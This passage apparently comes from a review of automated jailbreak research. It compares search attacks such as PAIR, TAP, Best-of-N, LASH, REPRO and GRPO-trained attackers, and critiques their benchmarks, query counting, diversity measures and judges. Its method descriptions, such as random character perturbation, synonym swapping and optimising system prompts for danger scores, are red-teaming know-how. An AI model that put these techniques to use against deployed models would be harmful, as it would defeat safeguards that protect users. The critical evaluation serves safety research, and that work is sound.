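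Gohil proposes an attack called JCB, which needs far fewer queries and also learns across requests. It starts with 20 stories and varies them by swapping synonyms. Each success adds 1 to the weight of the story that produced it, so the search uses that story more often on other requests. If one story had 20 successes and the others had none, its weight would be 21 out of a total of 40, and its chance of selection would rise from 5% to 53%.

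JCB can use at most 4,000 queries for all 400 requests together. It succeeded on an average of 26.7% of requests across the five Llama models, compared with 9.4% for AutoDAN-Turbo under the same limit. However, only JCB started with stories that a language model had written around two themes already known to work well. Gohil also took AutoDAN-Turbo's scores from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of rerunning the method.

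The main attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Kept between rounds | Score | Selection | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Separate conversations | Success or failure | None | Up to 90 per request |
| TAP | The best W prompts and their histories | 0 to 10 | Highest scores | Up to W × b per round |
| AutoDAN | A population of prompts | The target's loss | Lowest losses | Needs more than text |
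| GPTFuzzer | A pool of templates | Classifier | Successful variants join the pool | Up to 400 per request in Jiang and colleagues' test |
| ECLIPSE | A list of scored suffixes | 0 to 1 | Half the best, half random | Up to 400 per request |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A library of strategies | Judge's rating | Strategies that raised the score | Up to 360,000 per target model |
| REPRO | 24 prompts and a record of strategies | Success or failure, plus partial credit | Best three survive | Until success; 5,589 at most in the logged runs |

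### Sampling without feedback

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested an attack that does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. A program randomly changes the capitalization and letters of a request, sends the result, and repeats this until a judge accepts a reply or the samples run out. With up to 10,000 samples per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

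Success rose steadily over several orders of magnitude, roughly following a power law:

```
−ln(success rate)  ≈  a × N^(−b)
```

Here N is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left-hand side is zero when every request succeeds, so the formula describes how quickly the attack approaches a 100% success rate as N grows.

Beetham and colleagues' attack, LIAR, fits the same formula very closely. Its success rates of 33%, 60% and 79% for 1, 10 and 100 tries have negative logarithms of 1.11, 0.51 and 0.24, so each tenfold increase in tries divides the negative logarithm by about 2.2. That gives b ≈ 0.34 and predicts about 90% success with 1,000 tries. Three points are a weak test of a formula with two fitted constants.

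### How unequal requests produce a power law

A power law is surprising at first, because when each try at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance of failing N times in a row shrinks exponentially with N.

The explanation, which LIAR's results also suggested, is that p varies between requests. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. Each tenfold drop in p halves the number of requests. The table compares this mixture with a set of equally hard requests that has the same success rate after ten samples:

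| Samples per request | Success, mixed difficulty | Success, equal difficulty (p = 0.042) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 67% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 92% | Nearly 100% |

Each request's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of samples, at its own rate. Across the mixture, however, the share of unsolved requests halves with every tenfold increase in samples, because the first few samples solve the easy requests and most of the later ones go to requests with a very small p.

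The general argument takes one substitution. Suppose that near zero, the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1). For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so for large N:

```
share unsolved  ≈  C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pN) dp
                =  C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du      where u = pN
```

The last integral doesn't depend on N, which leaves N^(−b). When few requests remain unsolved, their share is almost equal to −ln(success rate), so the result matches the fitted formula. In the example, b is log₁₀(2), or about 0.30. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* This explanation also implies that a model without a long tail of very hard requests should depart from the power law.

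Search with feedback can help most with that tail of hard requests. When p = 0.1, ten fresh rewrites will probably be enough, and the failures teach little. When p = 0.0001, building on partial successes could save thousands of queries. A test on easy requests could therefore miss the benefit.

### Average queries per success

*MIST* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calculates that random rewrites succeed after an average of 1/α queries, where α is the share of rewrites that work. This is right for a single request, but the average can be misleading across requests of unequal difficulty. In the mixture above it is infinite, because the groups contribute 0.5 × 10, 0.25 × 100, 0.125 × 1,000 and so on, and these terms keep growing.

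Searches stop at some query limit, and many papers then average the number of queries over only the successful attacks. An attack that fails on every difficult request can therefore appear to need few queries. In Chao and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests to an early Claude model, but those successes took an average of 13.7 queries, compared with 23.7 on GPT-4. These averages alone make Claude look like the easier target, but if every failure used the full 90 queries, PAIR used about 2,900 queries per success on Claude and 120 on GPT-4.

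JCB's averages have the same problem. Gohil reports an average of 4.7 queries per success on Llama-2-7B, where the attack succeeded on 37% of 400 requests. If the run used all 4,000 queries it was allowed, it used about 27 per success, counting those on failed requests.

The MIST attack is some evidence for undirected sampling. Its stronger version swaps random synonyms until the target stops refusing, then restores as many of the original words as it can. The first stage uses the target's replies only to decide when to stop, not to choose words. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests by the stricter of two measures, compared with 34% for TAP and 19% for PAIR, and its successes took a similar number of queries. However, MIST generates candidates completely differently from PAIR and TAP. It may have done better because synonyms were an unusually good source of candidates for these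 models, rather than because PAIR and TAP gained nothing from feedback.

Success rates are no easier to compare across papers. These are four results for PAIR against the same model, Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Limit per request | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 90 queries | A safety classifier flagged the reply | 4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 400 queries | No refusal phrase, and a classifier flagged the reply | 53% |
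| Nafi and colleagues | 160 queries | No refusal phrase | 21% |
| Nafi and colleagues | 160 queries | No refusal phrase, and a high rating from a language model | 1% |

The last two rows come from the same replies, so the 20-point gap between them is due entirely to the choice of judge. The other gaps reflect a mix of differences in judge, query limit, requests and settings. For example, Jiang and colleagues added the markers that normally open and close a user's turn, which can affect how readily a model complies.

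### Tests that remove feedback

Jiang and colleagues come closest to a fair test of whether feedback helps. They ran ECLIPSE with and without its list of scored suffixes, keeping the proposer, judge and limit of 400 queries the same. Without the list, the proposer samples each suffix independently.

| Target model | Success with the list | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75% | 35% |
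| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 94% |
| Falcon-7B | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 95% |

On the hardest target, feedback more than doubled the success rate, and a 40-point gap over 100 requests is far too large to be chance. On the other three models, the success rate had almost no room to improve, but the list did save queries. On Vicuna, the average number of rounds fell from 9.2 to 3.4.

The scores may not be what helped. The list also includes the proposer's earlier suffixes, which could discourage repetition. Shuffling the scores among the suffixes would separate the two effects. If shuffled scores worked equally well, the benefit would come from greater variety. Increasing the budget from eight suffixes per round to 32 also helped a great deal, raising success on Llama 2 to 97%.

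REPRO gives a less direct answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed report 100% success on all 36 models they attacked, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. As they acknowledge, this means only that each search continued until its own judge accepted something. They kept query counts for 211 searches on five of the models, and these are more informative. The median was 24, the size of the starting population, so more than half the searches ended before any evolution took place. The mean was 161 and the longest search took 5,589 queries, which is consistent with a few requests being far harder than the rest.

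Those easy successes still involved some feedback, because up to eight of the 24 starting prompts could come from attacks that had worked on earlier requests. One set of searches, against GPT-4o-mini on a different benchmark, took a median of 66 queries, or two rounds beyond the starting population. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the higher figure to harder requests. But the longest search in that set used exactly as many queries as their 100-round experiment allowed, and that experiment had no stored attacks to start from, which may be part of the reason.

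The 100-round experiment removed one component at a time on 50 requests:

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full REPRO | 100% | 98% |
| Random choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| No combining of prompts | 90% | 90% |
| No carrying over of the best prompts | 90% | 94% |
| No analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |

REPRO seems to have solved a few more requests when it learned which strategies work. With so few requests, though, no individual difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The analysis of refusals, REPRO's most elaborate form of feedback, made no measurable difference. Every version used some feedback, since even with random strategies the search kept its best prompts and varied them. A run that drew all of its roughly 2,100 prompts independently would have been a better comparison.

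Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't rerun the rival attacks either. They copied scores from earlier papers that used different judges, models and budgets, and they say their tables are not a controlled ranking.

### Combining several attacks

Nafi and colleagues tested several attacks under a shared limit. Their own attack, LASH, first runs short versions of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, using at most 20 queries in total. It then chooses a set of the resulting prompts and gives each one a weight:

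```
w_i = exp(z_i) / [ exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_k) ]
```

A language model blends the prompts according to weights computed from z values, one for each prompt. With three prompts and z values of 1, 0 and 0, the weights would be 58%, 21% and 21%. A genetic algorithm begins with eight random sets of z values, keeps the best ones, and adds random noise to them to produce the next generation.

They attacked six models with 100 requests each, and limited every attack that queries repeatedly to 160 queries per request. These are the averages by the stricter measure, which also required a high rating from a language model:

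| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| LASH | 74.5% | 30 |
| TAP | 40.7% | 55 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 34.8% | 36 |
| PAIR | 27.5% | 91 |

The shared query limit makes this comparison fairer than most, but the choice of judge still favours LASH. GPT-4o-mini blended LASH's prompts, guided its search and decided whether the final reply counted as a success. The other attacks didn't use their judge to guide their search. TAP's 17% success rate on Vicuna-7B also looks suspicious, because TAP reached 68% on Llama-3-8B, and other studies found Vicuna-7B, the older model, easy to attack. In the HarmBench results that Gohil reproduces, TAP reached 51% on Vicuna-7B.

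LASH's lead over TAP was smallest on the newest target, GPT-5.4-nano, where LASH succeeded on 31% of requests and TAP on 24%. That difference could easily be due to chance. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASH succeeded on 79% of requests, and FlipAttack succeeded on 81% by transforming each request in one step, without a search.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from feedback. On Llama-2-7B, LASH had a success rate of 80%, compared with 49% when counting a success if any of the starting prompts worked. But those starting prompts had used at most 20 queries, while LASH could use 160. On GPT-4o-mini, replacing the optimised weights with equal ones reduced success from 85% to 24%. Equal weights leave only one blend to try for each set of prompts, so some of that drop probably comes from making fewer distinct attempts.

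The genetic algorithm often seems to have had few queries left after testing its first random blends. If the starting attacks used all 20 of their queries, an average total of 30 leaves ten for the search, and the first eight of those go to random blends. Testing random weights for the whole budget would show whether selecting among them makes a difference.

### General prompt optimisers as attackers

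Developers use automatic search to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (March 2026), Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues used three of these search tools to attack language models, replacing the usual measure of quality with a danger score. MIPROv2 uses a statistical model to choose promising instructions. GEPA has a language model reflect on past results and keeps a varied set of candidates. SIMBA improves the instructions using small batches of examples.

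The tools searched for one system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, that would make it answer many harmful requests. They used 150 requests for the search, and GPT-5.1 rated each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The mean ratings were:

| Target model | Before search | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
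| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

All twelve searches increased the danger score, so these tools can do harm without any redesign. The scores aren't comparable with attack success rates, because a mean of 0.35 could come from a third of the replies being very dangerous or from all of them being mildly so. The attacker needs control of the system prompt, which someone using a finished chatbot doesn't have.

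Shamsi and colleagues rank SIMBA as the most effective tool, followed by GEPA and MIPROv2. SIMBA did have the highest score on every model, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA on both open-weight models. The ranking would be doubtful even if it were consistent, because the tools ran with different preset budgets. The experiments also lacked a baseline that wrote the same number of system prompts without seeing any scores. The starting instruction was a single short sentence, so a handful of independently written alternatives might have achieved much of the increase.

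### The relative ability of attacker and target

All these searches depend on the proposer, and stronger models tend to write better attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this with more than 500 attacker-target pairs. They removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability, and measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

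More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The relationship was roughly an S-shaped curve:

```
gap            =  logit(attacker's test score) − logit(target's test score)
logit(success) ≈  k × gap + c          where logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )
```

Such a curve can be steep. With the invented values k = 2 and c = 0, an attacker and target that both score 60% on the test would give a success rate of 50%. If the target scored 80% instead, the gap would be about −0.98 and the success rate would fall to 12%. If the attacker scored 80% and the target 60%, it would rise to 88%.

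Attack success also correlated especially strongly with the attacker's scores on the social science parts of the test. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters more here than technical knowledge, although a correlation across models can't establish that.

The choice of proposer complicates most comparisons between search methods. If one paper runs PAIR with a weak open model as the proposer and another runs its own attack with a much stronger one, the second attack may do better even if its search method is no better. The proposer also limits how much extra queries can help, because picking the best of N samples multiplies the chance of a good rewrite by at most N.

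How well a model attacks depends on more than its general ability. When Jiang and colleagues used three small models to attack one another, Llama 2 was both the hardest target and the most effective attacker. The other two often succeeded against each other but did much worse against Llama 2. In REPRO, proposers with 7 billion and 24 billion parameters both reached 100% success. This is weak evidence about their relative ability, because each search could continue until it succeeded. The number of queries each proposer needed would be a better measure.

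## Measurements of variety in the attacks a search produces

A search that keeps producing near-copies of one prompt gains little from further queries, and a developer who trains a model on those prompts protects it against only one kind of attack. Wang and Huang's collapse theorem assumes that candidates become more alike, so it can't show whether they do. Other researchers have measured the similarity directly, mostly with attacking models that train on their own successful attacks.

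### Ways to measure variety

The most common measure uses embeddings of whole prompts. The cosine distance between two prompts is 0 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, averages this distance over all pairs of attacks written for the same request, then compares the result with the same attacker before training:

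```
attack diversity retention (ADR)  =  mean pair distance after training
                                     / mean pair distance before training
```

An ADR of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has gone. This is a harsher scale than Wang and Huang's dispersion, γ, which averages the distance of each prompt from the centre. For n embeddings of length 1:

```
mean pair distance  =  n/(n − 1) × mean of ‖v_i − v̄‖²
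```

ADR uses squared distances from the centre, so an ADR of 0.5 corresponds to a fall of only about 29% in the typical distance (√0.5 ≈ 0.71).

Shared word sequences measure wording instead of meaning. The Jaccard distance is 1 minus the share of sequences that two texts have in common, out of all the sequences in either. These two prompts are compared with "Which city is the capital of Australia?" using three-word sequences:

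| Prompt | Sequences in common | Jaccard distance | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the capital of Austria? | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | No |
| Where does Australia's national government sit? | 0 of 9 | 1 | Yes |

Strategy labels measure variety more coarsely. Tava's program assigns each successful attack to the closest of seven descriptions, such as framing the request as fiction or asking for the answer in another format.

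Researchers can also count the kinds of harm that the attacks elicit. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give two prompts a distance of 1 if a classifier puts them in different risk categories and 0 if it puts them in the same one. For a large set of prompts, the average is:

```
categorical distance  ≈  1 − (p_1² + p_2² + ... + p_k²)
```

Here p_1 to p_k are the shares of prompts in each category. If 90% of a set of trivia questions were about geography and 10% about history, the distance would be 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Yun and colleagues introduced this measure because some attackers had fairly high embedding distances even though most of their prompts fell into a few categories.

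### Attackers that train on their own successes

A proposer can learn by updating its own weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. This requires a gradient, but only of the attacking model's own probabilities:

```
gradient of E[r(x)]  =  E[ r(x) × gradient of log p(x) ]
```

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacking model writes prompt x, and r(x) is the score. The target contributes only r(x), so the attacker needs only text from it.

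Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular version of this training. It compares prompts written for the same request and gives each one a weight called its advantage:

```
A_i  =  (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r
```

If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. A lone success has an advantage of 3.87. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. The formula doesn't include how much a prompt resembles the others, so a successful copy of an earlier prompt gets the same advantage as a successful new idea.

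In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that their attackers, trained with GRPO, settled on a narrow set of framings, mostly fictional. The best target trained alongside these attackers failed on 4.7% of HarmBench test requests, down from 18.8% before training. On a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, the failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow training attacks explain the difference, but they didn't train a target on more varied attacks to check.

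### Three training runs

Tava tried to reproduce this narrowing in three runs with different random seeds. At the start of each attacker update, the attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests. After every second update, Tava trained the target, a small Phi model, to refuse attacks that had worked. Each run had 24 attacker updates and used 36,864 training queries.

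For the measurements, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests, which Tava tested against the original, untrained target:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after training | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Average length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
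| Successes framed as hypothetical or fictional | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers became much more successful as their attacks grew more alike, although variety didn't decline steadily. In the first two updates, ADR rose as high as 1.41 in run 1 and 1.66 in run 2. It first fell below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12, and later rose again at times.

Part of the decline comes from length, because training made attacks longer and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss of variety from 37–39% to about 30%. This adjustment is rough because the group of longest attacks has no upper length limit, and in runs 1 and 3 nearly all the later pairs fell into it.

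The strategy labels show differences that ADR doesn't measure. Runs 1 and 3 both had an ADR of 0.63, but run 1 ended with one dominant strategy, while the successes in run 3 were spread over four. The attacks in run 3 must have become more alike in some way that the seven labels don't capture.

Tava stopped training after seeing that all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75. Choosing the stopping point this way could make the final figures look somewhat worse than a fixed stopping point would have. It can't explain the whole decline, because two of the runs had already fallen to 0.77 and 0.79 eight updates earlier, and the third to 0.67.

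### The cause of the narrowing

One possible cause is the target's training. As the target learns to refuse more attacks, fewer kinds still work, and the attacker might concentrate on those. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested this with three new runs. One repeated the original set-up, one left the target unchanged, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

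| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Mean pair distance after 24 updates (0.211 before training) | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.151 |

Attacks on the frozen target also narrowed, so narrowing doesn't require a changing target. Tava concludes that training the target delays narrowing by about six updates. This conclusion is less certain, because each set-up had only one run, and the ADRs of the co-trained and frozen runs already differed by 0.16 after the first two updates, when their settings were still identical. With three earlier runs included, the four co-trained runs had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89 after 12 updates. A t-test of the frozen run's 0.496 against those four gives a p-value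 of about 0.08, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, but partly because the attacker learned less. At similar success rates, the attacks from this run were less varied than the co-trained run's and more varied than the frozen run's.

The distance between embeddings roughly halved in the co-trained and frozen runs, while the Jaccard distance between three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value of 0.95. The wording still narrowed, with more than 80% of the attacks in each of these two runs beginning with the same four words by the last four updates. A shared opening has little effect on Jaccard distance. Two 60-word attacks contain 58 three-word sequences each, and if they share only their first four words, they have two sequences in common and a distance of 0.98.

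Tava's explanation is that successful attacks are already more alike than attacks in general, and training makes attacks like them more common. The distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the distance between all attacks in every iteration, including the first. A random selection would average 100%, whatever its size. Attacks were also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. This advantage was almost the same for the frozen target, so it didn't depend on changes in the target.

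The similarity between successes also makes feedback useful, because earlier scores couldn't guide a search if similar prompts had unrelated results. Some narrowing may therefore be a normal result of learning, but it needn't come immediately. After eight updates, the co-trained attacker succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 92% of requests, and its ADR was still 1.105. Stopping early would have preserved its variety but produced fewer successes per attempt.

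Tava found little support for two other explanations. One was that each update used too narrow a sample of attacks, but the random selections of at most 512 were as varied as the full set. The other was that a few very large weight changes might have pushed the attacker into a narrow range of attacks, but the run with half the learning rate had only small changes and its attacks still became less varied.

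The proposed link between reward and narrowing is plausible, but it is untested because every run used the same reward. If rewards were driving the changes in strategy, strategies overrepresented among successes should have become more common in the next iteration. The correlation between a strategy's overrepresentation and its later growth was close to zero in the original three runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), though it was stronger in the new runs. All the runs also used the same judge, so the attackers may have learned what that judge tends to count as a success.

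### Language models in conversation

Text can also settle into a narrow range without any reward. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of the conversation soon stopped moving away from where it began. Over the last 500 rounds, the conversation's average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved considerably further from their starting points.

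Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including higher randomness, different instructions, mixed groups of models and occasional injections of random text, but none reliably restored variety. At the maximum randomness setting, one model's vocabulary grew 36-fold while its embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more varied increased the distance between separate conversations, but only because each one degenerated into different nonsense. Embedding distance is evidently unreliable for incoherent text, since nonsense lowered it in one experiment and raised it in the other.

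"Collapse" is a strong word for these results, because a conversation can stop moving away from its starting point without narrowing. A more direct measure, the effective number of distinct meanings relative to the number of statements, fell by only 0.02. Most conditions had three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed moderate improvements. The results are only indirect evidence about attacks, because the models had no goal and nobody scored or selected their messages.

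### Entropy bonuses and novelty rewards

One simple remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with an entropy bonus, which discourages the attacker from giving one token almost all the probability. They applied it to the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. They also tested OPEFO, which rescales the training signal from each token to keep entropy steady.

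| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Mean pair distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The bonus made the wording more varied, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found mostly new settings for the same basic approach. Increasing the bonus by 50% made the text incoherent. They conclude that a remedy needs to reward different strategies rather than different tokens.

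A novelty reward adds a bonus for attacks whose whole-prompt embeddings are far from those of earlier attacks, as in curiosity-driven red teaming (2024). A bonus that is too small has no effect, while one that is too large rewards unusual prompts that don't work. An attacker can also earn the bonus by changing the topic or style while keeping the same strategy.

Yun and colleagues tested whether this variety helps when the attacks are used to train targets to resist them. For each attack method, they trained targets to refuse 1,024 of its prompts, then attacked those targets with prompts from all the methods. Targets trained on prompts from a novelty-rewarded attacker resisted 82.9% of attacks on average, compared with 81.5% for targets trained on prompts from an ordinary reinforcement learning attacker with no novelty reward. The two attackers also used different training algorithms, so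 even this small difference may not come from the novelty reward.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, tries to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 4, 2 and 2, it should write them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, whereas an attacker that only maximises reward would always write the first. The GFlowNet in Yun and colleagues' experiments minimises:

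```
( log p(x) + log Z − log R(x) )²

R(x) = p_ref(x) × exp( r(x)/β )
```

r(x) is the average probability, according to the judge, that the target's reply is harmful. The factor p_ref(x), the original model's probability of writing the prompt, favours natural text, and β controls how much the score matters. Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is zero for every prompt when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

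Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model has the same ideal solution as a GFlowNet. In practice, the GFlowNet has the advantage that it can keep learning from stored prompts, including rare successes that the attacker no longer generates. In Yun and colleagues' test, targets trained on the GFlowNet's prompts resisted 91.0% of attacks.

However, even a perfect GFlowNet balances individual prompts rather than kinds of attack. If 99 rewordings of one attack and a single prompt of another kind all have the same R(x), the GFlowNet would write the second kind only 1% of the time. In practice, it may never find the second kind. Yun and colleagues observed that their GFlowNet tended to stay with easily discovered attacks.

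### Changing the target during the search

Yun and colleagues' own method, Active Attacks, removes the reward for attacks that the search has already found:

1. Train an attacker against the target and save the prompts that work.
2. Train the target to refuse those prompts.
3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its stored examples.
4. Repeat, then combine the prompts from every round.

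Targets trained on the combined prompts resisted 99.7% of attacks on average. The target's extra training added about 6% to the running time. Variety levelled off after five rounds.

The paper's headline comparison is less informative. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against targets trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against targets trained on Active Attacks prompts. Yun and colleagues call this a more than 400-fold improvement. But the two rates come from different attackers and different targets, and the smaller rate is so close to zero that a few more successes would change the ratio greatly. The 31% rate is still meaningful on its own because it shows that the GFlowNet had missed many effective attacks.

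This success may be compatible with Tava's finding that attacks narrow even when the target keeps learning. Tava measured one attacker that trained continuously, while Yun and colleagues pooled the attacks of several attackers that each started afresh. That pool could be varied even if every attacker was narrow, provided they specialised in different attacks. Tava's target also received only about 12 small weight updates each time, which may have left the attacker's usual approach effective.

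### Archives with one place for each kind of attack

An archive preserves variety by making candidates compete only with others of the same kind. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible candidates into cells and keeps the best one in each. Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied it to attacks on language models.

Suppose an archive of trivia questions has a cell for each rewriting technique, and its best reordered question has a 30% chance of causing an error. The search discards a new reordered question with a 20% chance, but keeps a question with added background detail that has only a 5% chance, because the cell for added detail was empty. Population searches that don't reward variety would probably drop the 5% question, even though later changes might improve it.

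*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) sorts prompts into 216 cells, using six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of length. The search filled 36 cells and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Many of the others may be impossible to fill, because strategy and encoding largely determine a prompt's length.

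A filled cell isn't necessarily a successful attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every archived prompt got the same middling score, which the judge gave to ambiguous replies. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, and its identical scores provided no basis for choosing between prompts.

The experiment also doesn't show that the archive helped, because Mitra didn't run the search without it. There are only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, and 30 generations of 30 prompts would be enough to test each combination 25 times. A program that tried each combination in turn might have found the same attacks.

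### Diversified restarts

Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, return to attackers that only write prompts and don't update their weights. Their method, DAGR, alternates between large and small changes:

1. Ask the attacking model for a prompt as different as possible from those in its memory.
2. Check that the prompt still fits the goal, then send it to the target.
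3. If it fails, try several close variations that disguise sensitive words.
4. If those also fail, add the original prompt to the memory and start again.

Zhao and colleagues argue that gradual improvement is difficult because scores often don't rise before an attack succeeds. They found that TAP's prompts tended to jump from the lowest score to the highest in one step. When scores jump like this, starting over is a reasonable choice.

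On HarmBench, DAGR succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o-mini, compared with 30% for PAIR and 17% for TAP. It used an average of 55 model calls per request, including calls to the attacker and judge, while PAIR used 226 and TAP 586.

These gaps probably overstate the benefit of variety. DAGR's instructions include examples of strong attacks and detailed advice on disguising words, so it differs from PAIR in more than its restarts. Results for the older methods were also unusually low. PAIR succeeded on only 28.5% of requests to Vicuna-13B in these tests, compared with 88% in Chao and colleagues' original tests, which used different requests and a different judge.

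### The cost of variety

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures variety alongside success and realism. Its attacking model receives only a description of a prohibited category, such as privacy violations, and writes thousands of prompts without seeing the target's replies. A prompt counts as successful only if all five sampled replies break the rule.

They then trained the attacking model on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts. For one version, they first removed near-duplicates from the successes by repeatedly finding the two most similar prompts and deleting one. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

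| Version of the attacker | Categories covered (of 14) | Success rate | Topics per category | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards ordinary user text | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes without near-duplicates | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
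| The same, with extra training on realistic prompts | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

A category is covered if more than 10% of prompts succeed. The number of topics comes from grouping the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. The realism score compares the predictability of the prompts with that of real users' messages, and a higher score is better.

Without training, each attempt to improve variety or realism lowered the success rate. Training on successes more than doubled the success rate but slightly reduced the number of topics. The true loss of variety may be larger, because in its weakest categories the untrained attacker probably had fewer than 1,000 successes to group into topics.

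Removing near-duplicates from the training data was by far the most efficient remedy. It raised the number of topics by 90%, while lowering success by 3.7 percentage points and the number of categories by one. The entropy bonus in Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker increased embedding distance by 13% but lowered success by about ten points. Removing duplicates probably worked better because it changes which attacks the model learns from, while an entropy bonus only makes the model's choice of words less predictable.

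But the two experiments measure different kinds of variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like Tava, compared attacks written for the same request, so any variety had to come from the approach or the wording. Hu and colleagues let the attacker choose any request within a category. Some of their 346 topics could differ in subject but share an approach, and a target that learned to recognise that approach might resist many of them.

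## Audits of what counts as a successful attack

Most of the success rates above depend on a judge. A search that maximises a judge's score can raise it without getting what the attacker wanted, either by finding replies that the judge scores wrongly or by changing the request into one the model would have answered anyway.

### Three kinds of false success

Suppose a developer has told a model to refuse arithmetic, and an attacker wants the answer to 17 × 24, which is 408. A judge counts each of these attempts as a success:

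| Failure | Prompt | Reply | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | Why do schools teach long multiplication? | A sensible account of maths lessons | The prompt no longer asks for the product |
| Useless compliance | In a story, a shopkeeper works out 17 × 24. What does she get? | "Of course! She gets 438." | The model complied, but the answer is wrong |
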